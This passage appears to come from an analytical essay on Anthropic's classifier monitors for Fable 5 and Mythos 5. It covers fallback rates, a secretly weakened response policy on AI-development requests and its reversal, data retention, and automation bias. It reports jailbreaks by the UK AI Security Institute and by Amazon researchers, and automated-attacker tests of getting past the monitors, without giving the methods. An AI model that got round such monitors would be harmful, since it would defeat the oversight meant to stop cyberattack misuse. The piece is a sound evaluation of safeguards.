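Some of the disruption to legitimate users is therefore deliberate. A tester with a signed contract gets a weaker model even when the monitor works as intended, because the request alone can't prove that the contract exists. A more accurate classifier would not help this tester, but a programme that verifies who the user is could. Anthropic runs such programmes for security and biology.

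### Four small percentages

Several small percentages describe Anthropic's monitors, and they are easy to confuse.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | Fable 5 sessions with a fallback |
| 5% | Short hacking tasks that an automated attacker completed with Fable 5 |
| About 0.03% | Traffic that Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard to affect |
| 0.05% | Queries that an earlier system, built to stop weapons misuse, would have refused |

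Fable 5's rate of 5% of sessions can't be compared directly with the earlier system's 0.05% of queries, because a session may contain many queries and Fable 5's monitors cover far more subjects. If a session had 20 queries, each with the same independent chance of a flag, a 5% rate per session would mean about 0.26% per query. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the wider range of subjects.

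The fallback rate also varies widely between users around the 5% average. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a biologist could see one in nearly every session. At the average rate, a user with ten sessions a week would have about a 40% chance of at least one fallback each week, if the sessions were independent. Anthropic has not reported what share of the flagged sessions were harmless, but most probably were, because harmful requests are rare.

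Refusal tests can miss false alarms that cause a fallback to another model. In Anthropic's test with sensitive but harmless prompts, Fable 5 refused 0.01% through the API and 0.49% on Claude.ai. A prompt that Opus 4.8 answered after a fallback would presumably count as answered, so the refusal rate could be low even if fallbacks were common.

The monitors seem to have barely reduced performance on ordinary programming. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses real software engineering problems, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%.

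### How well the monitors held up

Monitors flagged Fable 5 in 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5 had often done a lot of work first. Anthropic reports that the monitors kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its cyber evaluations, so much of that work may have been preparation. Nobody tried to evade the monitors in these tests.

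Anthropic also had an automated attacker try to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker could take up to 400 turns and go back whenever a monitor blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5, each with its normal safeguards. This is a large improvement, although Anthropic notes that some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made more progress in less time than these results might suggest. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about attacking computers. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably make it complete a long one. The institute called its findings interim and was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

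Another tester, which Anthropic does not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful questions, and none worked. This is compatible with the institute's result, because the institute developed its own attack.

According to the launch post, a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but nearly all of the attempts, about 100,000, targeted Opus 4.8 with similar monitors. About 2,000 targeted Fable 5. Participants also could not go back after a block or use highly automated attacks, both of which would help a serious attacker.

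### Hidden weakening and its reversal

Complaints about fallbacks on harmless questions began immediately. The day after launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a fallback, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The same question soon worked normally.

The hidden safeguard caused much more anger. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), it would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing leading language models, and users would not see this happen. Possible methods included rewriting the prompt, steering the activations and using small sets of additional weights. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

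In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust, and that takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can have a narrower target and cause very few false alarms.

This argument leaves out the people whose answers Anthropic never changed. Suppose Fable 5 gives a poor answer to 10% of difficult questions about machine learning for ordinary reasons, and the hidden safeguard spoils another 0.03%. Only about 1 poor answer in 330 would be deliberate, but a researcher could not tell which one. Anyone measuring the model's abilities would face the same problem, because a low score might be due to the model or the safeguard.

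Users need to see a fallback to complain about it, rephrase the request or go elsewhere. Hiding it also hides the monitor's mistakes from the people best placed to report them. The method may have had technical drawbacks too, since Anthropic reports that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning.

Late on the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests about developing language models would now fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests in the other areas already did. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped the restriction.

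### Tighter in June, looser in August

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to demonstrate how to exploit one of them.

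Anthropic disputed how serious this was. It found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that a US official confirmed the order, but the link between the order and the bypass comes from Anthropic's account. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern.

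Before restoring access, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the fix inconvenienced many programmers even though, by Anthropic's own assessment, the bypass had exposed nothing dangerous.

By contrast, an update to the biology monitor reduced fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own testing, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026). Anthropic rewrote the classifier's policy to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier on new examples. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now rarely cause a fallback. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still cause fallbacks, which now go to Opus 5.

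If the new classifier is right to allow the requests it no longer flags, about 85% of the old biology fallbacks were unnecessary, and the old classifier's precision on these requests was at most 15%. But Anthropic gives no miss rate for either version. It says only that the new one still generally flags harmful and risky research, so outsiders can't tell whether it misses dangerous requests more often than the old one did.

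Fable 5.1 followed in September. Kelly, writing on a software vendor's blog, quotes Anthropic as promising around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of that reduction probably comes from a change of policy, since Anthropic's system card for the new model says users may look for flaws in source code. The 60% figure doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from making fewer mistakes rather than blocking less.

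### When a release depends on its monitors

In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, an earlier model of similar ability, only to selected defenders. It released Fable 5 to everyone because it judged that its monitors had become strong enough. A monitor that makes such a release possible can reduce the share of attacks that succeed and still leave the public worse off, because each success may do more damage:

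expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × harm per success

The automated attacker completed 57% of its tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5, so it succeeded about 11 times as often with the weaker model. If real attackers succeeded at these rates and tried each model equally often, Fable 5 would cause more harm if each success with it did more than about 11 times the damage. The tasks were too short and simple to support an actual estimate, but the difference in ability is large. In Anthropic's test of writing attacks on Firefox, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%.

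Anthropic says that, besides using classifiers, it trains the model to refuse, looks for misuse afterwards and tries to shut down successful attacks quickly. It argues that these layers together make Fable 5's risks comparable to those of models already on sale. That may be right, but looking for misuse afterwards and shutting down attacks can only limit harm that has already begun.

Monitors also check only the traffic that passes through them. The system card says that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. The state could then run the model without any monitor.

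### Thirty days of stored conversations

A monitor that reads one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread over many requests. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar ability for 30 days to look for such attacks and to find false alarms. This includes traffic from customers who reach the models through another company's service.

This mainly affects businesses, since consumer subscriptions already included a retention period. Some businesses had negotiated agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, using these models voids such agreements for that traffic, and customers cannot opt out. Anthropic admits that the policy harms its relations with customers.

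Anthropic promises not to train models on the stored data, to log every time a person opens it and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. A thief could still steal the stored conversations, or a court could demand them. Even if it never triggered an alert, a hospital that sends 10,000 requests a day would have about 300,000 in storage at any time, some of them with patients' details. To avoid this, it could use Opus 5, a less capable model that Anthropic offers without retention.

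### Do people check less when a monitor is running?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement too readily. It could cancel a monitor's benefit if people relied on the monitor instead of checking for themselves. If a monitor catches a share m of the wrong answers, and a person catches a share h of those that remain, then

share caught = m + (1 − m) × h

Suppose a pharmacist working alone catches 60% of wrong doses, and the hospital adds a monitor that catches half of them. If the pharmacist stays equally careful and still catches 60% of what the monitor misses, the two together catch 80%. If the pharmacist comes to trust the monitor and catches only 10% of what it misses, they catch 55%, fewer than the pharmacist caught alone.

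In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts in Claude Code, paid testers grew less careful over a session. This is only indirect evidence of automation bias. The testers were making the decisions themselves, so the decline shows that repetition made them careless, not that they trusted a safeguard too much. Measuring automation bias would require comparing people who believe a monitor is running with people who know that none is.

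The same experiment suggests that relying on a monitor can sometimes be harmless. Auto mode caught nearly all the dangerous commands that the testers blocked, so testers who stopped checking would have lost very little protection. The danger is greater where people are good at finding errors and the monitor is not. The best detectors of false or unsupported statements still miss between a fifth and a third of them, and a pharmacist who reads carefully might catch many of those the detectors miss. A hospital could measure the effect of relying on a monitor by planting known wrong doses in a training exercise and comparing how many its pharmacists catch with the monitor on and off.
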